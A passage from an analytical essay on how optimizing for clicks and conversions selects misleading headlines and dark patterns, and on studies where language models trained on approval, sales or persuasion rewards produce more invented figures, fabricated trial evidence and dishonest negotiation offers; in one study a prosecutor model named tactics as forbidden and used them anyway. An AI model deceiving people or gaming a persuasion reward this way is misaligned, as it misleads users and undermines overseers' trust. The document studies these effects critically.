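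The formula also seems to have become less effective over time. Robertson and colleagues found that stories published later in the period had lower CTRs, and infer that the headlines worked best while the style was new. The site's layout and audience changed over the same two years, which may explain part of the decline. If fading novelty was the main cause, copying past winners would have worked less and less well.

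### What the clicks leave out

The archive records which headlines people clicked, but not what they believed when they clicked or whether the article disappointed them. It has no reading times for individual articles, only a daily average session length for the whole site, and no record of who came back. The studies described above all measured wording. None checked the headlines against the articles for accuracy or asked readers whether an article was what they had expected from its headline, so the studies cannot show whether misleading headlines tended to win, or by how much.

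Negativity is a poor substitute for that missing measure. One of the tests that Robertson and colleagues print was for a story apparently about rape in the armed forces. One headline asked people who support the troops to give them 12 minutes, and had a click-through rate of 0.21%. The other asked readers to imagine being raped at work by someone whose boss then tries to silence them.

The winning headline ended with "Your Boss Intentionally Tries To Shut You Up" and had a click-through rate of 0.92%, more than four times that of a competing headline. It was far more negative, but it also gave people a much better idea of what the story was about.

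A test from Ye and colleagues shows the opposite risk. Upworthy tried three headlines for an article about fracking, a method of extracting gas, in New York. A plain warning about the state's water supply had a CTR of 0.56%, and an offer to help in under five minutes had 0.72%. The winner, with 1.24%, called the artist Yoko Ono "The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking". Its lead over the runner-up is at the edge of what chance could produce. The claim can hardly be literally true. Some readers may have clicked because they enjoyed the obvious exaggeration and others because they believed the outcome depended on her, but CTR counts both the same way.

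Researchers could measure how misleading a headline is by showing it to people, asking what they expect to learn, and then having them read the article to see which expectations were wrong. Comparing the results with click-through rates within each test would show how misleadingness correlates with clicks, at least for Upworthy. Sudhir has already collected the text of articles that go with the headlines.

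### How blind the selection was

People who wanted clicks wrote every headline in the archive. According to Matias and colleagues, writers and editors proposed the packages they thought would be most influential, and had no neutral headline for comparison. They deliberately used the curiosity gap, in which a headline withholds a detail to win clicks. When the vaguer of two headlines won, it was often the more successful use of a technique the writers knew well, so the selection was not fully blind. But a writer who withholds a detail does not necessarily intend to give anyone a false belief, and the archive does not record what the writers intended for each headline.

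Negative wording is a better candidate for blind selection. Positive words made up 2.83% of all words in Upworthy's headlines and negative words 2.62%, even though positive words reduced clicks. Writers who knew this and cared only about clicks would have used fewer positive words. Perhaps they knew and accepted the loss, since Upworthy favoured uplifting stories. More likely, the effect was too small for them to notice, in which case the tests favoured negative wording without the writers intending it.

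Some evidence also suggests that people are bad at predicting winners. Ye and colleagues showed undergraduates pairs of headlines whose CTRs differed significantly and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The students chose the real winner 45% of the time in one survey of 202 respondents and 52% of the time in another of 339. Neither figure differs significantly from the 50% expected from guessing, and students who read the news every day did no better than the rest. A language model trained on the archive beat chance but still picked the winner in fewer than half of the tests.

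These students were not editors, and they were asked which headline they liked, not which one other people had clicked. Experienced writers might do better, but a survey of 249 professional writers gives some reason for doubt. Most were current or former journalists, with about 14 years of experience on average. The Journalist's Resource, which covers research for journalists, reports that they did not share ordinary readers' preference for simpler headlines. *Reading dies in complexity* also examined that preference in the Upworthy tests.

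If writers cannot predict which of their headlines will win, a test can select a phrase that wins because readers misunderstand it, even if its writer meant it as an obvious joke.

At Upworthy, an editor could still reject the winning headline. Editors of Yahoo's front page had less opportunity to do so. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's procedure. Editors wrote several headlines for an article, and for the first hour after publication the software showed each visitor one of them at random. From then on, everyone saw the headline with the highest CTR. The first hour accounted for about 24% of all showings, so roughly three quarters used the headline chosen by CTR.

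An hour is a short time to judge a headline, even by its clicks. Mao and colleagues, who worked for Yahoo's parent company, found that the winners' CTRs after the test differed by an average of 12% from their CTRs during it. They proposed a bandit algorithm that would update its estimates every five minutes for up to 48 hours. In simulations based on Yahoo's data, it got 3.69% more clicks than the existing procedure. The algorithm can adjust if a headline's appeal fades during the day, but not if readers feel cheated by the article, because they have already clicked by the time they read it.

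## What experiments and web surveys show about dark patterns

News sites test headlines for clicks, but shops and subscription services more often test for conversion rate, the share of visitors who complete an action such as buying or signing up. Conversions are imperfect evidence of what people want, even though they take more commitment than clicks. Some are mistakes, as some clicks are, and others come from people who gave in because declining was too much trouble.

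A dark pattern can raise the conversion rate by converting people who would have declined on a clear screen. It may also annoy some visitors into leaving, but most of them were probably trying to decline anyway, so losing them hardly lowers the rate.

### An identity-theft plan that nobody had ordered

Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how large the gain can be. In the first experiment of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 1,963 American adults, chosen to resemble the US population, filled in a survey about privacy. The researchers then told them they had been enrolled in a data protection plan that was free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. They led participants to believe they would have to pay unless they declined, and told them at the end that the plan did not exist.

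One group saw a neutral screen with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons. A second group saw mild dark patterns, starting with a screen that offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, or "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason for declining. The aggressive version also showed up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and then a screen asking whether people were sure they wanted to decline, where answering "No, cancel" signed them up.

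| | Neutral | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as declining | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit during these screens | not applicable | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger in a comment box | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

A company that measured only sign-ups would choose the mild version over the neutral one, and the aggressive version over both. With acceptance rates of 11.3% for the neutral version and 25.8% for the mild one, a test would need only about 110 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The aggressive version's advantage over the mild one is less certain than the table suggests. Both groups saw the same first screen, yet 24.2% of the aggressive group accepted on it, compared with 19.2% of the mild group. The later screens cannot have caused that gap, so they probably added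 about seven percentage points rather than twelve.

If the company also tracked anger or departures, it might reject the aggressive version, but it would have little reason to reject the mild one. Even if the small difference in anger between the neutral and mild groups is real, detecting it reliably would take more than 50,000 people per group. The mild version made people slightly less interested in a follow-up survey (4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5), so tracking whether customers return might reveal some damage.

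### Sign-ups by people who thought they had declined

Some of the people who accepted may have been worn down rather than misled, and these results cannot separate the two. The second experiment in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, with 3,777 participants, provides more direct evidence that people were misled. After participants had made their choice about a similar plan, the researchers asked half of them whether they would "prefer not to decline" it. A third (33.4%) answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of them knew, when asked later, that they had accepted. The conversion rate was therefore about twice the share of people who knowingly signed up.

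Measuring satisfaction might not expose such a problem. One version of the offer promised a free month and put the later price in small grey type at the bottom of the page. Another falsely warned that only three trial memberships were left. Both put people in a better mood than the neutral version did, so they would have passed a check that used mood as a guardrail metric.

The price made little difference. At $8.99 a month 19.8% of people accepted, and at $38.99 17.3% did, a gap that chance could explain. Some people may have ignored the price, but a likelier reason for others is that the first month was free and they planned to cancel after it. In all, 73.7% said they were at least somewhat likely to do so. Strahilevitz expects that far fewer would actually cancel, but the experiment could not test this because nobody had a real subscription.

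An average conversion rate also doesn't show who is affected. Acceptance rose from 7.2% without dark patterns to 17.8% with them among people with no education beyond high school, but only from 17.8% to 22% among those with a bachelor's degree or more.

Paid survey participants who never enter a card number may be less careful than shoppers, so the exact rates may not apply to real checkouts. *Dark patterns in online shopping* provides some independent support for the direction of the effect. It tested several dark patterns in a hypothetical shop, and all of them increased impulsive purchasing.

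### Counting dark patterns on 11,000 shopping sites

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to find out how common such designs are. Like a shopper, it opened product pages, chose sizes and colours, added items to the cart and went to the checkout, but without paying. It covered about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 popular English-language shopping sites.

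The software cut these pages into about 13 million pieces of text, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest into 10,277 groups of similar wording. A researcher picked out 1,768 groups that might contain dark patterns, and the team examined them along with screenshots and the sites themselves. The team found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the total. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), and notices about what other shoppers were doing (313).

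Many of these messages may have been true. To look for false ones, Mathur and colleagues had the crawler revisit sites with changing messages every four hours for five days, and they inspected the code behind some messages. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive, because the offer continued after time ran out or the timer restarted. Altogether, they found deceptive messages on 183 sites, about 1.6% of those they crawled.

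Both percentages are minimum estimates. The method relied on text, so it missed most tricks that depend on colour or layout, and it did not cover home pages or anything that happens after a purchase. The researchers also could not check notices that a shop generated on its own servers.

Some shops had bought their dark patterns from outside companies. The team identified 22 that supplied notices about other shoppers' activity, and found their software on 1,066 of the sites. Two of these vendors openly advertised fake messages. One had a page titled "Fake it till you make it", and the other promised to create fake orders for selected products. Beeketing, the most widely used vendor, had a plug-in that let shops enter invented sales, which the shop platform Shopify temporarily removed.

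### Why a screen does not reveal its origin

A crawler records only the finished page, so it doesn't record how a misleading timer got there. The page can be identical whether a designer planned the timer, an A/B test selected it, or the shop copied it from a competitor or installed it with a plug-in.

Mathur and colleagues found that dark patterns were more common on more popular sites. This is consistent with the idea that testing spreads dark patterns, since popular sites can run more tests, but also with the simpler idea that popular sites spend more on marketing.

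A site's code is sometimes a better clue to intent. Most of the sites with false activity notices generated them at random, for example by picking a random number of people viewing a product. An A/B test cannot write that code, so somebody must have decided to invent the figures. But that person may have worked for a vendor, and the shop's owner may never have asked where the numbers came from.

Luguri and Strahilevitz tried to infer intent from the screens of Sony's PlayStation Plus subscription. A customer who wanted only one month had to go through at least five screens to turn off automatic renewal while signing up, but could turn it off more easily later. They concluded that Sony had deliberately made it harder at sign-up, while admitting that they had no hard data. Their explanation is plausible, but a team that tested only the sign-up screens and kept whichever version brought in the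 most revenue could have produced the same difference without planning it. Internal records can help distinguish between these explanations, as they do for tests at the finance company Credit Karma.

### Shop pages written by language models

When a language model writes the page, researchers know exactly what the instructions were, so they can rule out some of these origins. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people used ChatGPT to build product or checkout pages. Every result contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT didn't warn about any of them. The instructions asked for more purchases or newsletter sign-ups, but not for deception.

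Chen and colleagues then ran a much larger audit of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3, which were leading models at the time. Newer models have since replaced them and may behave differently. Each model wrote 15 common parts of a shopping site, such as a search panel, a cart and a membership cancellation form. The researchers told the models to act as expert web developers and make each component closely resemble one on a real shopping site. One version of the prompt contained only these instructions. A business version added nine goals, including maximizing sales and minimizing abandoned carts, and a user version added seven usability principles, such as clear feedback. Each model made every component six times with each version, for a total of 1,080 components.

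The models also had to explain why each component looked as it did, what would make it appear, and what users could do with it. Four people with backgrounds in interaction design compared the components and explanations with a published catalogue of dark patterns. The analysis included a pattern only if at least two of the four people had identified it.

By this standard, 55.8% of the components contained at least one deceptive design, and 30.6% contained two or more. With no added goals, the share with at least one was 52.5%. The business prompt raised it to 68.3%, and the user prompt lowered it to 46.7%, though the decrease could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, and Gemini and Grok had the highest, at just over 60%.

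How often deceptive designs appeared depended far more on the type of component than on the model. All 72 banners for special deals contained one, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of cancellation forms. Only 5.6% of search panels and 6.9% of order-tracking pages did.

These rates overstate deception in the sense of creating false beliefs. Of the 1,061 deceptive designs the annotators identified, 226 used colour, such as a bright red button, to encourage an action. A red button may put pressure on users, but it does not give them false information. Another 114 designs left out information, often a privacy notice that a real site might display elsewhere on the page. Other examples are closer to deception, such as products shown with high ratings but not the number of people who rated them.

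Chen and colleagues also compared their results with the 2019 crawl and concluded that models rely more on visual tricks than human designers do. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the crawl searched text and would have missed most visual tricks on human-made sites.

### What the models gave as their reasons

Persuasion was often quite explicit in the models' explanations. These included claims that red would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales" and that green would create a positive association and encourage people to return. In some explanations, a membership form would pop up after a non-member added something to the cart, with no way to close it. The picture of the form alone would not have shown that it blocked the purchase.

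Such explanations suggest that the process was not blind, since the model's own text connected the design to its expected effect on users. They are weaker evidence of what caused the design, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any colour. Under the business prompt, a reason about boosting sales may also only repeat the instructions.

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested three new prompts meant to reduce the problem, using six of the component types and two of the models. In this smaller set, 54.2% of components had deceptive designs under the original prompt with no added goals. The share was 48.6% when the prompt told the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, 45.8% when it defined such designs, and 38.9% when it listed twelve human values, including privacy, informed consent and autonomy.

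The differences between the prompts were not statistically significant overall. The reduction came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 of 36 components to 11 with the list of values, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

### Imitation and selection

No A/B test chose these components, so imitation is the most obvious explanation. Language models learn from text and code, much of it from the web. Lin (2026), in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, argues that models trained on a web full of dark patterns may reproduce them as standard design, but the paper proposes a study and has no results yet. Chen and colleagues did not trace any design to training data either. Their prompt asked for components like those on real shopping sites, so a model that copied those sites was following instructions. Imitation may not be the whole explanation, because developers also train models on people's ratings,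 which is a kind of selection.

Over time, imitation and A/B testing should favor different dark patterns. A model that imitates will reproduce a common pattern even if it doesn't increase sales, whereas a test tends to discard a pattern that lowers the conversion rate and can keep an unusual one that raises it. Nobody showed the audit's components to shoppers, so it is unknown which of them a test would have kept.

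A language model can also introduce dark patterns into the designs being A/B tested without anyone asking for them. If each draft has a 52.5% chance of containing a deceptive design, as under the prompt with no added goals, about 95% of sets of four independent drafts will include at least one. All 72 deal banners had a deceptive design, so a shop testing only those drafts could not have chosen a version without one, whatever it measured.

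## What happens when language models are trained on clicks and sales

A company that uses a language model to write headlines or shop pages can also train the model on its A/B test results. In a test, the company keeps the winning version of one page and discards the others. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to write, so that it produces more text like the winners. This also changes what the model writes for articles and products that nobody has tested. If some versions won by misleading people, the model's later text may mislead people in the same way.

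### Two ways to train on test results

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In a simple method called rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two or more drafts for the same article, an audience picks its favourite, and the other drafts are discarded. The model then trains on the favourites as if they were correct answers, which makes it more likely to write similar text.

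Suppose the model writes two drafts each time and 10% of its drafts mislead. If a misleading draft beats an honest one 60% of the time, 11.8% of the winning drafts will mislead, and a model that copied the winning drafts perfectly would mislead at the same rate. Even if misleading drafts always beat honest ones, the share would be only 19%. One round of picking a winner from two drafts can at most double the share of texts with a given trait.

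Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the losers as well. Each training example is a pair of texts for the same article, a winner W and a loser L. The software compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original and adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(W)/P₀(W)) − log(P(L)/P₀(L))])

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, P₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely, and the loser less likely, than under the original model. A smaller value of the setting β allows the model to move further from the original.

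DPO can amplify a small advantage enormously. Suppose a word gives every headline the same advantage over an otherwise identical headline without it. If training ran to its theoretical end point, the result would be

new odds of using the word = old odds × (odds that the word wins a pair)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the exponent is 10. A word that wins 60% of its pairs has winning odds of 1.5, and 1.5 to the power of 10 is about 58. If the original model used the word in 0.7% of its headlines, the trained model would use it in 29%. If the word won 62% of its pairs, the trained model would use it in 49%. These figures are idealized, because real training stops earlier and has limited data, but they show why a model can use a word far more often than it appeared in any set of past winners.

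### Headlines that turned "shocking"

When marketing researchers fine-tuned a language model on Upworthy's headline tests, it produced more clickbait. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) proposed a way to prevent this in *Why it Works*. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a later version of the same work, gives results for 23,437 headlines. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also increased hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common. The model overused its five favourite words, and words outside the 500 most common practically disappeared.

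Selection alone could not have caused this. Upworthy's tests had about four headlines each, so a word in 0.7% of the drafts could appear in at most 2.8% of the winners. The articles had not become more shocking, so many of the new headlines must have exaggerated, although the researchers measured style and did not count false claims. Upworthy's readers never saw the new headlines and might have tired of the word.

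The remedy was to give the model explanations of why headlines succeed. The researchers used a second language model to generate hypotheses from small batches of winning and losing headlines, for example that readers respond to a clear protagonist or to details relevant to them. They kept a hypothesis only if including it improved the generated headlines across the training data, then used a search to find the best combination. They added the chosen hypotheses to the model's input during fine-tuning. In their account, the hypotheses limit the direction in which the model changes, while β limits the size of the change.

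Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for standard fine-tuning. The new headlines had less clickbait and hyperbole and a richer vocabulary. Neither penalizing clickbait directly nor using hypotheses from human experts improved every measure at once. According to Sudhir, the method did much better than standard fine-tuning when only a quarter of the tests were available.

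The preference is modest and is still a form of approval. The method can use the curiosity gap, a clickbait technique, as one of its hypotheses. A model could follow it skilfully and still give readers a false idea of the article, so the method would need a separate check of each headline against its article.

In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) treat clickbait as an excess of ordinary techniques such as emphasis. They leave the writing model's parameters unchanged and use two guide models as it writes, one to steer it towards engaging wording and the other to steer it away from clickbait. The guides learned from Reuters headlines and exaggerated versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, rather than from clicks. They can therefore recognize a clickbait style, but their training data do not show which headlines readers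 misunderstood.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and social media users

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval with sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts. Both models are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters. A training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so even a small company could afford one.

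For each item, a model wrote two versions of a text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom read both and chose one. El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning to train the models on the versions that most characters chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the models to predict the characters' comments. GPT-4o judged the texts that the original and trained models wrote for 1,024 new items per task.

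| Share of texts that the judge flagged | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
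| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most rates rose, but usually by very little. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The trained model also gained almost nothing, since the simulated shoppers chose its pitches only 50.08% of the time. The judge also found more populist language, which need not mislead anyone, and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

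The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 after text feedback. In one example, the news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the trained model's post said 80. The increase from about 17 to 49 is too large to be chance, and choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the number, so training must also have changed the model in some other way. Perhaps it learned to include more figures in its posts, which would give it more chances to get one wrong.

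In Llama's social media posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training. That fall may be partly noise. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, the untrained Llama model's rate was 5.86% instead of 7.78%, even though no audience had influenced that model.

The second audience consisted of demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man with little education and a low income who lives in a city. Sales misrepresentation and populism rose again. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Across the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, the rate of harm rose in 18 with the first audience but only 13 with the second. Qwen's social media disinformation rose again after text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, but fell slightly after rejection fine-tuning.

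### Gains and harms from different training runs

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 6.3% increase in sales together with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and similar pairs of figures for elections and social media. The paper's detailed results show that the sales and election pairs combine figures from different training runs.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
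|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% more misrepresentation |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism |
| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement (Qwen, text feedback) | The same |

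The mismatch exaggerates the harm in sales. In elections, it understates the rise in disinformation and overstates the rise in populism. The 6.3% increase in sales means that simulated shoppers, who had to buy one of two products, chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024.

Deception also cannot explain much of the gains. After text feedback, the judge flagged 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of them had won their comparisons, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. The trained models might therefore have kept most of their advantage if someone had filtered out the flagged texts.

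### How far to trust simulated audiences and automated judges

The first simulated audience was made up of characters from a dataset of fictional biographies. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The characters saw only the two competing texts and could not look up the product or read the news article, so an invented detail could count against a text only if it sounded implausible. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrication.

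Asking a language model what it would click is also a poor guide to what people click. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested this on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines with clearly different click-through rates. Before training on click data, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier tests, the small model reached 86.5%.

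The untrained model often erred by favouring headlines with question marks, which tended to get fewer clicks. A model trained on the choices of such a simulated audience would learn to write question headlines that real readers ignore. Simulated shoppers may also be too easy to persuade. Jung and An cite one study in which simulated customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who did not buy. They also cite a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that such studies often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size.

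Training the simulated audience on real behaviour helps with headlines but not with everything. In Jung and An's tests on watch time, a trained model correctly predicted which video people would watch for longer only 56% of the time. Their headline results suggest that a trained model represents some of the features that attract clicks, since it predicts clicks so well. The study does not show that the model represents what readers will misunderstand.

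El and Zou checked their simulation against people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. The analysis treated all 925 answers as independent, though they came from only 38 people, so the result is less certain than its reported significance implies. The question was only about persuasion, and the participants had no way to notice a false claim because they did not have the original product listing.

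The automated judge counted an election statement or social media post as disinformation if it contained any number that was not in the source. This rule would flag a correct figure from the model's general knowledge but miss a false claim that contained no number. For sales, the judge had to decide whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimized unfair or deceptive conduct, which, taken literally, is different from whether the pitch itself deceives.

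El and Zou compared the judge's labels with human labels on 20 examples of each kind of harm. For misrepresentation, they agreed on 18. This doesn't show that the judge is reliable when misrepresentation is rare. The judge flagged fewer than 1% of the original Qwen model's pitches, and if it wrongly flagged just one honest pitch in 200, about half of those flags would be false alarms. The comparison included only ten honest examples, far too few to detect an error rate that low.

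Despite these problems, Qwen's social media posts show that training a model for approval can make it invent more figures even when the prompt asks for accuracy. The simulation cannot show how often this happens in companies or how much real customers would reward it.

### Invented evidence in a mock trial

A later experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), used a setting in which false claims are easier to identify. A language model played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability.

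Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. They trained two models as prosecutors. Before training, the smaller one raised a sceptical juror's probability of convicting from 10% to about 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised it to 96%. Over the same period, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, selling houses and giving nutritional advice.

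The tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief included misrepresentation, pressure and false information, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, and inventing evidence may have been easier to learn than arguing well.

Some of the prosecutor's false claims may have been errors rather than lies. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor its own false claims and asked whether they were accurate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing that the claims were false, and worse still when they had to answer as the prosecutor. But when the prompt listed the forbidden tactics, the models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their written reasoning and then used it anyway. A company that found false claims in its advertising therefore could not assume either that the model had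 knowingly deceived anyone or that it had made an innocent mistake.

Telling the model which tactics were acceptable helped at first, and training it on honest examples helped more. Both effects faded as training continued to reward persuasion alone. Similarly, in El and Zou's experiment, Qwen invented more figures despite an instruction to stick to the facts. Teaching the prosecutor to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them, but barely changed the number of improper tactics it used.

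Penalties worked better: when each improper tactic reduced the reward, the number of such tactics fell by more than half. However, persuasion improved by only about 27%, compared with roughly 75% or more without penalties. Starting from a stronger model's honest examples gave a better balance between persuasion and avoiding improper tactics. These results depend on one language model, which played the juror, identified the improper tactics and applied the penalties. The prosecutor may partly have learned to avoid wording that this model recognized.

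Studies of bargaining show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models trained to get the best deal for themselves became stronger and less honest negotiators, even though deception was not specifically rewarded. Their language stayed bland, but their offers were dishonest. By contrast, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in the rate of deception, which rose by only two percentage points after a short period of reinforcement learning in favour of the business.

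### A sales agent trained on real conversations

The experiments so far all trained models on simulated audiences or old headline tests. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a commercial sales agent that learned from 4.6 million real customer conversations. One stage of its training used 190,000 pairs of sellers' messages sent at similar points in a conversation. In each pair, the preferred message came before progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Another 34,000 examples taught the agent not to make claims missing from the shop's catalogue or offer discounts the shop's policy did not allow.

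Javo then ran on 100 websites, which randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no agent. Visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy, book or leave their details than those who chatted with the GPT-5.2 agent. Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's. Return rates were about the same with Javo as with no agent.

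So training on sales need not make a model less accurate if accuracy is also part of the training. Both agents also had access to the shop's catalogue, and a filter checked their prices, discounts and policy statements. But Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and there was no independent statistical review. The paper also gives two different margins, 7% and 10%, for its comparison with human sales staff.

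Tannenbaum also tested a version without the examples about unsupported claims and discounts, though only offline. With simulated customers, it scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling, compared with 7.01 for the full version. On a benchmark that requires an agent to follow a shop's policies while helping customers, it succeeded on 58% of tasks, compared with 73% for the full version. The difference in sales scores is small enough to be chance, but a company choosing by sales score alone would have picked the version that broke the rules more often.

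## Language models inside live ad and headline systems

Some of the largest online platforms now use language models to write ads and headlines, and use people's clicks to decide which texts to show and to train the models.

### The loop, step by step

A complete system repeats five steps:

1. A language model writes several versions of a headline or ad.
2. A bandit algorithm, or a ranking model that predicts clicks, chooses which version each user sees.
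3. The platform records who clicked.
4. Engineers turn the records into pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which texts will get more clicks.
5. The language model writes practice texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The improved writer then goes back to step 1.

Training uses a reward model because it needs far more drafts than a platform could show to real users. People can read the drafts between steps 1 and 2, before any user sees them, and engineers may read samples before releasing a retrained model. The rest of the loop can run without anyone reading a headline. Published systems differ in how much of the loop they automate and in who, if anyone, reads the text before users do.

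### Email subject lines at Nextdoor

An early system automated only part of the loop. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, emails people about individual posts and used to take the first few words of the post as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which ChatGPT wrote the subject lines instead. For one post, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which had a click-through rate only 56% as high.

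Zeng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's version scored worse because it looked like marketing. But the cut-off sentence also hid what the petition was for, so people had to click to find out. Nobody designed it as a teaser; the software happened to cut the sentence at that point. ChatGPT's version may have served people with no interest in chickens better, because it let them ignore the email.

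Nextdoor then trained a reward model on about 50,000 examples from its tests and used it to choose between the two subject lines for each post. On new pairs, the model picked the winning line 67% of the time. Compared with the old method, choosing lines this way raised sessions by 1%, whereas always using ChatGPT's lines had lowered them by 2.8%, even with a better prompt. Software compared the reward model's predictions with new clicks every day and triggered retraining if accuracy fell by more than 10%. The company did not deploy a fine-tuned version of the model that wrote the subject lines, because fine-tuning on the winners had brought almost no improvement in offline tests.

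To prevent misleading subject lines, Zeng and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it. For a post that opened with "Good morning neighbors", ChatGPT chose a line about a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car. Extraction makes invented facts less likely, but an accurate quotation can still mislead out of context. They describe the reward model as a second safeguard against misleading, clickbait-like text. Because that model learned only from clicks, it could guard against such text only where readers had avoided it.

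### AdLlama on Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook, also retrained the language model that writes the ad text. In its Text Generation tool, an advertiser writes an ad and the model suggests variations. The advertiser selects up to five texts, edited or not, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. The tool's first models were trained to imitate example ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a successor trained on click data.

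Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of ads that people had written. The ads in each pair differed only in their main text, and Facebook had shown each ad at least 2,000 times. A reward model learned to predict which one had the higher click-through rate. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the writer to maximize

predicted click score − β × (KL divergence from the earlier model) − α × length

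The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term penalizes the ad-writing model for moving too far from its original version, which helps prevent runaway changes like the spread of "shocking" in headlines written by a model trained on Upworthy's tests. The length term counteracts a tendency to write long ads. Nothing in the formula depends directly on whether an ad is true.

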